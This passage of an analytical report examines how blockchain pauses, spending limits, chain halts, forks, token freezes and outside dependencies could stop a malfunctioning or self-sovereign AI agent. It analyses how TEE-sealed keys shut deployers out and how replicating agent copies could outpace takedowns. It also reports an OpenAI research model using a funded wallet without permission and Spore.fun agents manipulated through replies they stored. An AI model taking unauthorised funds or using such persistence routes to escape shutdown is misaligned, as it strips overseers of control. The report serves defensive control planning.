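These times aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues timed each pause from the start of the incident and included victims who never paused. Elem and Talmon measured from the first credible alert and included only cases where somebody intervened. After the 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge, six days passed before anyone noticed, a delay that Elem and Talmon's method would leave out. Some of the apparent progress since 2022 therefore comes from the difference in method, although monitoring has improved too.

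The 87.8% for votes is the average of just five scores (100, 73, 100, 66 and 100) and mostly measures recovery. On the Sui blockchain, validators had already frozen $162 million of a $220 million theft before the vote, which decided who would get the money back. Gnosis Chain's vote also concerned money that an earlier freeze had stopped. The Ethereum community's 2016 fork and VeChain's list of blocked addresses both dealt with thefts that had already happened. Only MakerDAO's vote responded to an emergency still in progress. These cases don't suggest that a vote would stop a malfunctioning agent.

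The councils' lead over fixed keyholders is also weak evidence. One or two unusual cases could shift an average of nine cases, and the two groups faced different attacks. Sorting the cases into categories involves judgement. After a reviewer questioned the figure for votes, Elem and Talmon moved one case from the votes category to the councils and another to the keyholders.

### What a 30-minute pause is worth

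The trading firm's clients are losing $500,000 an hour, so waiting out the 48-hour timelock costs them $24 million. If a guardian pauses the agent 30 minutes after the alert, they lose $250,000, and the timelock can then run while the agent is paused.

A council that took 60 to 90 minutes would cost the clients $500,000 to $750,000. A three-day vote would cost $36 million, most of the wallet. Any delay before the alert adds to the loss. If the agent goes wrong at midnight and nobody looks until eight in the morning, the clients lose $4 million before the 30 minutes begin.

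Even a prompt pause leaves the clients holding whatever the agent has bought, and the agent can't sell any of it until trading resumes. If the price is falling, the wallet keeps losing value during the pause. A module-level pause that blocks purchases but permits sales would limit this problem.

If the agent instead spends all $20 million of its ether on the worthless token in one order, the guardian has nothing left to save once the transaction goes through. A blockchain transaction either happens in full or not at all, so the guardian cannot stop it partway. Many thefts are just as sudden. With a flash loan, an attacker can borrow a large sum, use it to manipulate a contract and repay it within one transaction.

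Zhou and colleagues found that in 103 attacks, or 56%, the attacker put the attacking contract on the blockchain before using it. Defenders could in theory have read its code and paused the targeted contract before the attack, but in 2022 the researchers knew of no tool that did this in real time. When the fault is in the agent itself, there may be no suspicious contract to find.

### Automatic breakers and spending limits

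A circuit breaker pauses a system automatically. Stock exchanges have used them for decades, and the New York Stock Exchange halts trading when an index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar mechanism for a bridge between blockchains. The bridge's contract divides the value of its collateral by what it owes. Above a ratio of 1.15, it works normally. Between 1.05 and 1.15, it tightens withdrawal limits and charges more for risk, and below 1.05 it stops money from leaving. In a replay of 18 months of market data, the design cut the worst-case shortfall by 73% compared with an ordinary bridge.

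The trading wallet could have a breaker that stops the agent after a 10% loss. To measure the loss, the contract would need a price for everything in the wallet, but this agent is buying a nearly worthless token at higher and higher prices. If the breaker valued the token at its last trading price, the wallet would seem to be making a profit. The firm would need a price source that the agent's own purchases couldn't move.

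Some automatic systems run outside the contract, watching the blockchain and sending a pause transaction when they detect an attack, which still takes time. Others check a transaction before it goes through. Elem and Talmon describe the Phylax Credible Layer, which lets developers specify conditions that must never occur. The computer that orders a network's transactions simulates each one first and drops any that would cause such a condition. This can prevent a loss that takes only one transaction, but only if someone specified the right condition beforehand. Linea, a layer-2 network, adopted the system in January 2026.

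A spending limit needs less foresight. It restricts how much can leave, whatever the reason. Ahmadvand and colleagues give a formula for the most that an attacker can take from a contract with a rate limit and an emergency stop:

loss ≤ min{V, C₀ + rΔ}

V is all the money at risk, C₀ is the allowance available at the start, r is the rate at which the allowance refills, and Δ is the time until somebody notices and stops the contract. Suppose the trading agent has an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day. If somebody stops the contract after 30 minutes, the agent can lose at most about $1.02 million, even if it tries to spend the entire $50 million in one order. If that takes a week, the maximum loss rises to $8 million.

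Ahmadvand and colleagues replayed past bridge attacks in a model and found that a limit of this size, with a stop after one hour, would have cut total losses from $3.52 billion to $123 million. That assumes the controls work everywhere and the attacker can't remove them. If the attacker can raise the limit, the bound goes back to V. The limit also has to cover every way funds can leave. Users often give a contract standing approval to collect tokens from their wallets, and nine of the attacks in the model exploited such approvals. An agent allowed to grant approvals freely could therefore get around a limit that covers only its trades.

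Spending limits also restrict an agent that is working properly. A contract can measure the amount an agent spends more easily than the quality of its trades, so good trades count toward the limit too. At $1 million a day, the firm would need about seven weeks to move the whole $50 million into safer assets during a crash.

Permissions can also expire. The wallet might accept the agent's key for seven days and then require the firm to renew it. If the firm's staff are asleep, locked out or out of business, the agent stops anyway. With the limit above, even an unmonitored agent could lose at most $8 million before its permission ran out.

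Allen and colleagues argue that guardrails on what a model reads and writes will be inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure, and that developers need defences in the surrounding system. Limits in the wallet contract are one such defence. An agent that has fallen for a scam may ignore its instructions, but it can't raise the wallet's limit.

### The Balancer attack of November 2025

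Balancer is an exchange where people trade against pools of tokens that other users have deposited. *Emergency Pause*, a documentation page for the exchange's second version, said that an emergency pause would be available for the first three months after launch. After that, nobody would be able to use it, including Balancer itself, and the exchange would become "unstoppable". Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* explains that a permanent power to pause would leave users dependent on whoever controlled the project years later, and nobody could be sure that those people would be honest or free from outside control.

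Later Balancer pools typically had a pause window of six months, counted from the deployment of the factory, the contract that creates the pools. A pool from an old factory could therefore be impossible to pause from its first day. In 2023 thieves exploited a flaw in one type of pool. *Payload PR*, a proposal to Balancer's voters the next year, concluded that the project could have prevented every loss if it had been able to pause all the affected pools. The proposal introduced version 6 of a type called the composable stable pool, with a pause window of four years. Existing version 5 pools kept their expired windows, which nobody could reopen.

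Both versions contained the same undiscovered mistake. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* explains that the code rounded an amount down where it should have rounded up, so some traders paid slightly too little. The difference was normally negligible, but the attacker made it significant by draining a pool almost to nothing and then making dozens of tiny trades within one transaction. Balancer had commissioned more than a dozen audits. In *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), Trail of Bits, one of the auditors, recommends monitoring and secondary controls in addition to better testing.

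The attack began at about 07:45 UTC on 3 November (Rekt's *Balancer* has a detailed timeline). Hypernative, a monitoring company that Balancer had authorised to pause the newer pools, detected strange trades at 07:46. Its automatic system triggered within about 20 minutes, and a minute later every version 6 pool that could be paused had stopped. Version 5 pools had no pause switch, and the attacker drained them on one blockchain after another. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) calculated in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* that $128.64 million was taken in under 30 minutes.

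Certora's engineers identified the rounding mistake at 10:30, more than two hours after the pause. Hypernative's system only had to detect that something was wrong. No one could have written a correct upgrade when the pause took effect, because the mistake had not yet been identified.

The remaining pools were still in danger after the first theft, because the attacker had published a helper contract on the blockchain that other people could reuse by changing a couple of addresses. The first copycat struck at 08:39. At least 27 other projects had copied Balancer's code, including the flaw, and attacks on them were still going on a week later, according to Rekt.

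The two pool versions had the same flaw on the same morning but different pause windows, which is about as close to an experiment as real incidents get. The comparison is imperfect because the versions held different amounts of money and the thief may have preferred the older pools. The overall figures don't isolate the effect of the pause either. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports Balancer's final count as $45.7 million protected or recovered out of $121.1 million, which includes money that other projects and friendly hackers got back afterwards.

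Balancer has since extended the window during which its exchange can be paused. The documentation for its third version calls the old three-month limit "hopelessly naive in retrospect", because a serious flaw in the second version took more than two years to surface. The new window is four years, the longest that the designers expect this version to be in use. If the exchange is paused when the window closes, it can stay paused for up to six more months while the team works on a fix. After the attack, in a proposal published by Goverland, Hypernative also asked for permission to pause pools in the third version and, in the worst case, the central contract that holds their money.

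### When the pause does the damage

Anyone with the power to pause a contract can misuse it. *Payload PR* acknowledges that someone might coerce Balancer's keyholders into pausing the pools and then removing everybody's right to restart them. Depositors could still withdraw, but the exchange would be permanently shut down. MakerDAO, now called Sky, has retired its system-wide emergency shutdown. Elem and Talmon link the decision to the danger of a malicious shutdown and the difficulty of unwinding everyone's positions. A rival of the trading firm that controlled the pause could profit without stealing anything, by freezing the agent when it needed to sell.

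A pause can also trap the money it was supposed to protect. Balancer's early documentation stated that users could always withdraw during a pause, but its later documentation states that this depended on the pool. In Balancer's second version, only later pool types had Recovery Mode, an emergency withdrawal feature, and a hostile group controlling governance could have paused a pool without turning it on. In the third version, anyone can turn on Recovery Mode during a pause. If the trading wallet blocked withdrawals while paused and the guardian then lost its key, the clients' $50 million would be stuck permanently unless the code let someone else lift the pause or ended it automatically.

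An emergency pause can also fail because its guardian doesn't respond. Ahmadvand and colleagues score emergency stops from 1 to 5. A multisig can score 5 only if it requires at least two keyholders but not all of them, so that a thief with one key can't misuse it and one absent keyholder can't block it. A pause that needs every signature scores 3, the same as a pause with a single key. An untested pause can score at most 4. A pause with no end date and no exit for users can score at most 3, because an indefinite freeze also deprives people of their money.

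Even a group that responds can be slow, especially when thieves hold some of its keys. During the October 2024 theft, Radiant's council had to pause contracts on several blockchains. The attack started at 15:46 UTC, and the last pause took effect by 17:40. The project didn't finish removing the compromised signers until 22:10.

Lido, which pools and stakes users' ether, lets a committee pause certain contracts quickly while token holders take longer to decide what to do. Lido's *GateSeal* describes a fixed-length pause that the committee can't prolong. The committee's power to pause expires on a set date. If token holders need more time, a separate mechanism can extend the pause until they have decided.

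## Chain halts, forks and asset freezes

A contract with no upgrade key or pause function still depends on the blockchain that runs it. The chain's validators, the nodes that propose and approve new blocks of transactions, can stop working, which halts every contract on the chain. They can also switch to software with new rules that block an address or move its money. The company that issues a token can often freeze it wherever it is held, including in such a contract.

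### Halting a whole chain

On 6 October 2022 an attacker used a forged proof to withdraw 2 million BNB, the currency of BNB Smart Chain, from a bridge. The chain had no single control that could halt it, and BNB Chain (2022) explained afterwards that its team had contacted the validators one by one. There were 44 validators, 26 of them active, in different time zones, which delayed the halt. According to Cryptonewz's *BNB Smart Chain Resumes Operations After $100M Exploit* (2022), the chain was running again by about 06:40 UTC the next morning, with an update that blocked the attacker's accounts. BNB Chain also promised a vote on whether to freeze the stolen funds, although the update had already frozen them.

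The stolen BNB was worth about $570 million. *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025), a report by the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, estimates that $100 million to $110 million left the chain. BNB Chain's own early estimate, reported in Blockworks' *Binance's Crypto Dips on Heels of Confirmed Exploit on BNB Chain*, was $70 million to $80 million. By either estimate, more than 80% stayed on the chain. But the halt also kept everyone else on the chain from using their money overnight. A borrower whose collateral was losing value on other markets couldn't add more, and an honest trading agent couldn't sell.

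Stopping a chain usually takes fewer validators than changing it. On Sui and Cosmos Hub, for example, new transactions need approval from validators with more than two thirds of the stake, the tokens they lock up as security. Validators with just over a third can therefore block all new transactions, but they can't move anyone's money on their own. Bitcoin is much harder to halt because any miner who keeps working can extend the chain. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while some other chains have had several.

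Halts have continued in 2026. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes an attacker who spent $20,200 on voting tokens and won control of two applications holding $9.5 million on Neutron, a blockchain that was already winding down. Neutron stopped, and then the validators of Cosmos Hub, a larger chain connected to it, stopped their own chain for all users for about 24 hours. During the halt they moved 1.73 million ATOM, the Hub's currency, from the attacker's wallet to a multisig wallet run by validator companies. The attacker had already sent $1.8 million to Ethereum.

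In September, someone took about 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from Liquid Network, a side network for bitcoin. Its developer, Blockstream, disabled the nodes that connect it to Bitcoin and asked exchanges to stop accepting Liquid's tokens (White, *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network after attackers claiming to be whitehats*). Cosmos Hub's validators then halted their chain again to fix a flaw that nobody had exploited. CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026) gives the planned restart time as 11:00 UTC on 1 December.

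### Changing the rules

A fork is a change to the rules that nodes enforce. A soft fork adds restrictions, such as a ban on transactions from a thief's address. A hard fork allows something the old rules forbade, such as moving the thief's money without the thief's signature. Nodes running the old software reject a hard fork, so the chain splits in two if enough people refuse to upgrade.

Ethereum split this way in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract and held more than a tenth of all ether. On 17 June an attacker used a bug to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million, into a second contract. The fund's code locked the money there for about four weeks, which gave people time to argue about what to do.

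Developers first wrote a soft fork to block any transaction that touched the fund. They dropped it after researchers pointed out that attackers could use it to swamp the network for free. A node would have to run each transaction to find out whether it touched the fund, and would collect no fee for the ones it discarded. Blocking a sender is easier than blocking a contract that other contracts can call, because a node can check the sender's address before running the transaction.

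The hard fork took effect on 20 July. It left the old transactions on the record and moved the fund's ether, including the stolen part, to a new contract where investors could collect refunds, so it was not a true rollback, though people often call it one. Most miners, exchanges and users adopted it. A minority kept the old rules, and their chain still runs as Ethereum Classic, where the thief kept the money. Everyone else who had held ether before the split had coins on both chains. At first, a payment on one chain was often valid on the other too, so people could copy it across, and some exchanges lost coins this way.

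Sui's validators could act much faster because the software already had a blocking function. On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. According to Bybit, validators added the thief's addresses to their configuration files and restarted their nodes, which froze $162 million. The other $60 million or so was already gone. To get the frozen money back, Sui needed an upgrade that moved it without the thief's signature. Validators with 90.9% of the stake approved this before the end of May, and the Sui Foundation abstained. The money went to a multisig that required four of six keys, shared among Cetus, the foundation and the security company OtterSec.

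After the Balancer theft of 3 November 2025, Gnosis Chain's validators adopted a soft fork that froze $9.4 million. According to Elem and Talmon, the board in charge of the chain's bridge also temporarily stopped several major tokens from leaving, which affected holders who had nothing to do with the theft. The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* reports that on 12 December Philippe Schommers, the project's head of infrastructure, announced a hard fork to return the money. Node operators had ten days to upgrade. Coinspeaker's *Gnosis Chain Warns of Validator Penalty Post Balancer Hack Recovery Hard Fork* (2025) confirms that the fork took effect on 22 December, seven weeks after the theft, and adds that validators who didn't follow it risked losing rewards or, in extreme cases, part of their stake.

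On a layer-2 network, a few people can freeze assets without asking the validators. In April 2026 a thief stole $292 million from Kelp DAO, an investment project, and left some of it on Arbitrum, one of these networks. Within three days Arbitrum's Security Council, a committee with emergency powers, seized 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). According to the council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), it used a single transaction to upgrade a contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, move the ether without the thief's key using a new function, and restore the original code. Other users could trade as usual. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the ether.

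All these recoveries depended on the stolen money staying on the same chain. Validators on Sui have no power over coins on Ethereum, so they cannot recover funds that a thief has already moved there.

### Freezing a token

A stablecoin's contract usually contains a list of blocked addresses. The transfer function checks the list, and the issuer can add to it without asking validators or holders. On 11 January 2026 Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, froze $182 million in five wallets on the Tron blockchain. The Block's *Tether freezes $182 million in USDT tied to five Tron addresses* (2026) quotes the company as saying it acted on a formal request from law enforcement. The agency had been working on the case for several months before the freezes. Elem and Talmon link the wallets to Venezuela's state oil company, but Tether did not name an owner in its statement.

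A freeze keeps tokens from moving but doesn't transfer them to anyone. Some issuers can also destroy tokens in one wallet and create the same number in another. StakeWise, which issues tokens backed by staked ether, recovered $20.7 million from the Balancer thief this way. Its emergency multisig represented seven parties, including only one from StakeWise's own team. Afterwards, the team started a vote on whether to give up this power.

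Token freezes barely affect other users directly, unless the frozen address belongs to a contract that holds many people's money, in which case the freeze affects all of them. But every holder is exposed to the issuer's judgement. Tether's terms allow it to freeze addresses voluntarily if that "appears reasonable and necessary" to the company. According to an analysis cited by The Block, Tether has frozen about 30 times as much since 2023 as its nearest competitor, Circle, which froze $109 million. The circulation of Tether's coin, USDT, is only about two and a half times that of Circle's, so the gap is probably due more to policy than to size.

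### How many chains can freeze funds

Bybit's researchers examined 166 blockchains after the Cetus theft and found that 16 could already freeze funds. Five had a public list of blocked addresses in their code. Ten, including Sui, used configuration files that outsiders can't see. The last, HECO, kept its list in a smart contract, so an administrator could block an address immediately without restarting any nodes. Another 19 chains could add this ability with fairly small changes. Many of these belong to the Cosmos family, whose software already blocks certain internal accounts. Adding a thief's address would require a hard fork and a little new code.

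The researchers developed their method on Sui, used an AI model to search all the code, and then checked the results by hand. The model wrongly flagged Symbol because users there can refuse tokens from particular senders, which is more like blocking someone on social media. It also missed freezing code for Plume in a second code repository. The report describes the Plume mistake but doesn't include Plume in either of its final lists.

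A chain outside both groups isn't necessarily safe from intervention, because the scan measured how much of the necessary work a chain had already done, and a determined community can do the rest in a crisis. Sonic and Flow were among the 166 chains scanned and in neither group, but Sonic froze an attacker's addresses in November 2025, and Flow restricted 1,060 accounts the next month after someone created counterfeit tokens. Ethereum, which had the most famous fork, is also in neither group. The list of 19 has proved more accurate, since it included both Arbitrum and Cosmos Hub.

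### Broken promise or continuing consent

Critics say that reversing one theft breaks the promise that a chain will treat every valid transaction alike. During the Gnosis debate, Ignas, a pseudonymous commentator, argued that the soft fork had already done that damage. He also asked where the interventions would stop. If validators act when a theft exceeds 5% of the money on the chain, why not at 3%? Developers might also become careless if they expect a rescue. Another participant would accept a fork only under strict rules fixed in advance.

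Supporters reply that node operators have always been free to choose their software, so immutability lasts only as long as they keep choosing the same rules. The developer Lefteris Karapetsas wrote that "choosing not to act is not neutrality". Schommers argued that the Gnosis fork left the chain's history intact, and that validators should use their power openly while working towards a future in which nobody has it.

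It is convincing to say that users consented to the DAO fork, because people who disagreed could keep their coins on a working chain with the old rules. This fits Gnosis less well, because validators who kept to the old rules faced penalties. Sui's users can hardly have consented to the blocking function, since it had been in the software since April 2023 but the public only learned about it when validators used it. Votes like Sui's also count stake, so they show what large holders and validators accept and may not reflect ordinary users' views.

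Elem and Talmon tried to measure opinion of interventions by using software to score the tone of 271 forum and social media posts about them. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and the average was 0.028, which is almost exactly neutral. They nonetheless take it as a sign that communities tend to accept interventions. Only three of the posts were about Gnosis.

### What this would do to an AI agent

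Suppose the trading firm's wallet contract is immutable. The issuer of the $30 million in stablecoins could freeze them if it acted before the agent swapped them. The clients couldn't use the money either until the issuer lifted the freeze. The $20 million in ether has no issuer, so the firm would have to persuade Ethereum's validators to intervene.

They would probably refuse. In the cases above, validators acted against thieves or to fix flaws. The agent's trades were valid and authorised, and reversing them would take money from the people who sold it the worthless token, some of whom may have done nothing wrong. Ethereum's community also declined to fork to release the money trapped in Parity's wallets, although it was worth more in dollars than what the DAO thief had taken and nobody else had a claim to it.

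A fork is more plausible against a contract that keeps harming people, such as the pyramid scheme an agent might launch. Validators could block or empty that contract. But the fork would not affect the model behind it, which runs on an ordinary server and could publish the same code at a new address within minutes. The model could also move to another chain, where different validators would have to debate a fork from the beginning. If the fork were contested, the scheme would also survive on the chain that kept the old rules, as the DAO theft did on Ethereum Classic.

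Blocking the agent's own addresses has a similar weakness. Creating a new address is free, and VeChain had to block 469 addresses after one theft of $6.6 million in 2019. The block traps the money in the listed addresses, but the agent can receive new funds at others. A token freeze likewise affects only one token. If the agent can pay for its server in ether, it can keep running even after losing all its stablecoins.

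## AI agents that hold their own keys and money

An agent that pays for its server in ether usually has an owner who can use its key to empty its wallet and leave the server bills unpaid. Some developers deliberately give up this power by sealing the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), where only the agent's program can use it. The developers can then no longer spend the agent's money.

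### How a sealed key shuts out the deployer

If the trading firm did this, the process would look roughly like this:

1. The firm publishes the agent's program and starts it inside a TEE on a rented machine.
2. The program generates a private key there. The key never leaves the TEE, but the program gives out the matching public address.
3. The chip issues an attestation containing the program's hash and the address. Clients can compare the hash with the published code and check that the code never reveals the key or takes orders from the firm.
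4. The clients put their money under the control of that address. Every trade now needs a signature that only this program can produce.

Giving an AI agent its own keys and money is meant to protect clients from the firm behind it. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people who had worked on such agents, analysed ten recorded talks, and found that trust was the main motive. One developer explained that investors needn't worry about the people behind an agent suddenly selling its tokens, because no person has the keys.

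Developers can seal passwords too. In an early experiment, TEE_HEE, Nous Research gave an agent exclusive control of an Ethereum wallet and an X account. Another developer told Hu and colleagues that his own team couldn't get into its agent's email.

A sealed key is only as safe as the rule that decides which program may use it. The same developer's system could let a single keyholder, a multisig or a vote approve updates to the agent. Whoever approves updates is the agent's upgrade authority, and could approve a version that sends them all the agent's money. Clients therefore need to check the update rule as well as the attestation.

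The firm could also include an off switch, but only before launch. Hu and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they argue that a switch defeats the purpose by putting a person back in control. The clients mainly fear theft, and a guardian who can pause the agent but can't touch the money doesn't expose them to it. One interviewee suggested a similar arrangement, in which a group of "counselors" could freeze an agent or co-sign its upgrades. The clients would still have to trust the guardian not to stop the agent at a bad moment.

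### What a sealed agent still depends on

No one can access a sealed key, but the machine's operator can still shut it down. The agent also depends on several other outside services.

| Dependency | Who can cut it | How fast | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (running the language model) | The company that serves the model | Immediately, by closing an account | Another provider, or open weights |
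| Hosting | Whoever operates the machine | Immediately, by switching it off | Another host with a suitable TEE |
| Attestation | The chipmaker, by revoking a certificate | When someone next checks the certificate | Another maker's chips |
| Money | Token issuers, exchanges, customers | Immediately for a freeze, but possibly years if the agent has savings | Other tokens, new income, gifts |
| Platform accounts | Social networks, shops, banks | Immediately, by suspending the account | A new account, if the agent can pass the checks |

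Closing an inference account is the easiest of these measures for a defender, provided the agent uses a company's private model. If the model has open weights, other providers can run it, so no single provider can stop the agent. Hu and Long (2026) point out in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* that some services already sell open-weight inference for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Such a service has no account to close and may not know which requests come from the agent. But a sealed program can switch providers only if its code allows it. If the code names one model and the provider retires it, the agent stops, and its deployer can't repair it.

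To cut off an agent's hosting, a defender has to find the machine it runs on, which a blockchain address doesn't reveal. The machine's operator can then switch it off, even without being able to read anything inside. A network of independent hosts makes the agent harder to stop, because another machine may take over.

Revoking a chip's certificate prevents a running program from proving to anyone new that it is genuine, but doesn't shut it down. Careful clients will avoid the program, and a service that stores backup keys may refuse to release them. Chipmakers revoke certificates to deal with compromised hardware, and revoking one to stop a single agent could also affect other customers' software. Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia all make TEEs, so no one company can shut sealed agents out of the market.

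An agent's money is subject to token freezes and to checks at exchanges and custodial wallets. Marino and Juels warn that an agent could learn to use the exchanges with the weakest checks. They suggest that platforms able to freeze funds could ask for evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check on a phone, before letting an unusual payment through.

An agent that runs short of money might also take someone else's. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June an OpenAI research model couldn't get free tokens to test a trading app, so it used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value, and the model was trying to finish its task, not to keep itself running. Still, a defender who plans to stop an agent by cutting off its funds can't assume it will spend only what it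 has earned.

Platform accounts matter most to agents that depend on publicity. X limits every account to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from users of its developer tools, and can suspend bots it considers manipulative. Shops and banks can also refuse agents. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan are blocking agents that can already pay.

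A game developer in the interview study said that most agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". He thought only an AI whose logic was entirely in smart contracts would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network. Hu and colleagues conclude that no higher power can shut down an agent on this kind of infrastructure, but their interviews don't support that for the agents people had actually built. The study is better evidence of why developers want such agents, since most of the interviewees make or sell the technology.

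### What happened at Spore.fun

In December 2024 Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computers with TEEs, released sealed agents into a live market in an experiment called Spore.fun. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the first agent, traced the agents' transactions and held two interviews with the developers.

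Each agent started by issuing a meme coin, a token people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble, and paid for its TEE with the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent's program created a child agent with its own wallet and slightly different settings. An agent whose coin did not reach that value within a set period, for example 14 days, was supposed to self-destruct.

Under the reproduction rule, the first agent produced 13 descendants over four generations. It had two children, called Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. By 18 May 2025 none of the descendants was still running, but the original agent was, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

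The host had its own rule for shutting down agents, so the 13 deaths don't show that agents can't pay their bills. One of the developers told Hu and colleagues that the server stopped running an agent if its market value fell for two weeks. Hu and Rong add that the developers had a kill switch they could use on any agent at any time. The project's slogan was that only AI may create AI, and the keys were sealed, but the people who ran the servers could still halt everything.

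The agents also needed human help. Automated traders known as snipers watched the parents' public wallets and bought up each new coin in the same block as its launch, which left little for anyone else. The developers changed the launch procedure twice to get around them. Without those changes, the snipers might have ended the experiment in its first generation.

Strangers could influence the agents without a key, because the agents stored every reply they received on X and used it in later posts. Some users repeated an insult until an agent began to echo it. Others flooded an agent with messages about a token until it treated the token as its own. A defender could try the same thing, but the result is too unpredictable to rely on for stopping an agent, and thieves have the same access.

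Adam and Eve ran identical code, but within two weeks Adam's posts rejected any human role in designing its descendants, while Eve's welcomed one. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' different memories and the randomness of language models, not to any intention. An attestation would have been equally valid for both agents, since it covers the code and gives little indication of how an agent will behave after weeks of conversation.

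Botao Amber Hu is an author of this study, the interview study, the afterlife proposal and Hu and Fangting's work on inheritance, so agreement among these four works is weaker support than agreement among four separate groups would be.

### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on money than on keys. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains the resources it needs and keeps operating without ongoing human involvement. Such an agent might have an ordinary key that its deployer can also use, while an agent with a sealed key could still depend entirely on its deployer for money. The paper describes four levels on the way to full independence.

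| Level | What the agent can do | What is left for a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts, computers and money | End the process or revoke its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shut down its host or account, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies elsewhere and pass on keys, instructions and memory | Remove copies faster than new ones appear, or cut off something they all need |
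| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its own strategy, tools and code | The same, with countermeasures that keep up with the changes |

To reach level 2, an agent must expect to earn at least as much as it spends:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. Suppose an agent earns $60 a day and spends $25 on inference, $5 on outside tools, $12 on servers, $3 on transaction fees and $5 on failed attempts. Its costs total $50, leaving a surplus of $10. If an online marketplace bans it and its income drops to $45, it loses $5 a day, without the defender having to find its server or wallet.

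But the agent won't stop until its savings are gone. With $3,000 it could absorb that loss for 600 days. The $114,000 in the first Spore.fun agent's wallet, if it kept its value, would cover costs of $50 a day for more than six years with no income. Cutting an agent's income can keep it from growing, but it is too slow to help in an emergency. At level 2 the defender can stop the agent much faster by having the host turn the machine off.

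Level 3 removes that option, because copies on other machines carry on. Qu and colleagues state the condition for this as a race:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Self-copying agents grow in number only if new copies appear faster than defenders remove them. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days on average, and defenders can remove three copies a day. If there are 20 copies, they produce two new ones a day at first, and defenders clear them all in about 11 days. If there are 40, they start by producing four a day and number about 60 after the same 11 days. Copying and removal are equal at 30 copies, so defenders with limited capacity benefit greatly from starting early.

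The inequality treats removals as separate events, which may overstate how hard the agent is to stop. If every copy uses the same model provider, that company could halt them all at once. The inequality may also understate the difficulty, since a single surviving copy with enough money can start over.

The two conditions also limit each other. If the copies compete for the same work, worth $600 a day in total, and each costs $50 a day to run, only 12 can cover their costs, far fewer than the 30 they would need to outgrow the defenders in the example. Running more than 12 would draw on savings.

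At level 4, a ban or a new identity check may work only until the agent changes its approach. Qu and colleagues imagine a cycle in which the agent makes a change, tests it, and reverts it if it fails. They acknowledge that current systems often break things that used to work when they modify themselves. Some level 4 agents might therefore disable themselves. The analysis covers only agents that keep the top-level goals their developers set.

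### Whether agents can earn a living yet

Qu and colleagues' central claim is that self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term. They argue that wallets, servers that accept cryptocurrency, and models that can do paid work already exist. The evidence on earnings is thin. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, where a leading agent completed 2.5%. That result is from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since, so it gives little idea of what an agent could earn today. The test also measured completed work, not profit. Qu and colleagues note a lack of thorough tests that count revenue and cost together, as their own condition requires.

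Two reported figures allow a rough comparison of income and running costs. One developer reported that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The makers of another system, MiniMax M2.5, put its running cost at about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that running cost would have about $32 a week left for servers, fees and mistakes. This suggests that an agent could break even on some narrow kinds of work, although the figures come from different systems and the blog income passed through a platform that could have stopped paying.

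The agents that have made the most money did so through publicity. Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the artist Andy Ayrey, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and a meme coin associated with it briefly reached a value of $1 billion. Spore.fun's agents also relied on meme coins. Qu and colleagues consider such agents fragile because they have only one source of income, which a platform could end by changing its policy.

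Other work from 2026 also treats self-funding as unsolved. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) classifies agents by their autonomy and by how people can trust them, and agents that fund themselves from blockchain income fall into one of its emptiest categories. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) presents an agent on a test version of the Solana blockchain, whose nodes reject any step that would separate the agent from its key. The paper still lists economic self-maintenance and decentralised custody as open problems. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) explores funding by connecting a language model to the internet and a means of payment, and giving it a budget that serves as its "metabolism".

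Allen and colleagues' point that operators can still shut down an agent's servers is compatible with the near-term claim, because their survey describes current agents, and Qu and colleagues concede that no fully self-sovereign agents exist yet. The two groups disagree about how reassuring this is. Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that cloud companies and governments will keep control by arguing that control affects how common these agents are, not whether they exist. They add that even a few could do great harm, as early malware and botnets did.

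That reply is fair, but making such agents rarer is much of what a defender is trying to do. The near-term claim would be much stronger if someone could point to an agent that had paid all its bills from ordinary work for several months and then resumed on a second host after the first one shut it down. Spore.fun didn't come close to this, and the copying experiments that Allen and colleagues cite didn't complete the full sequence.

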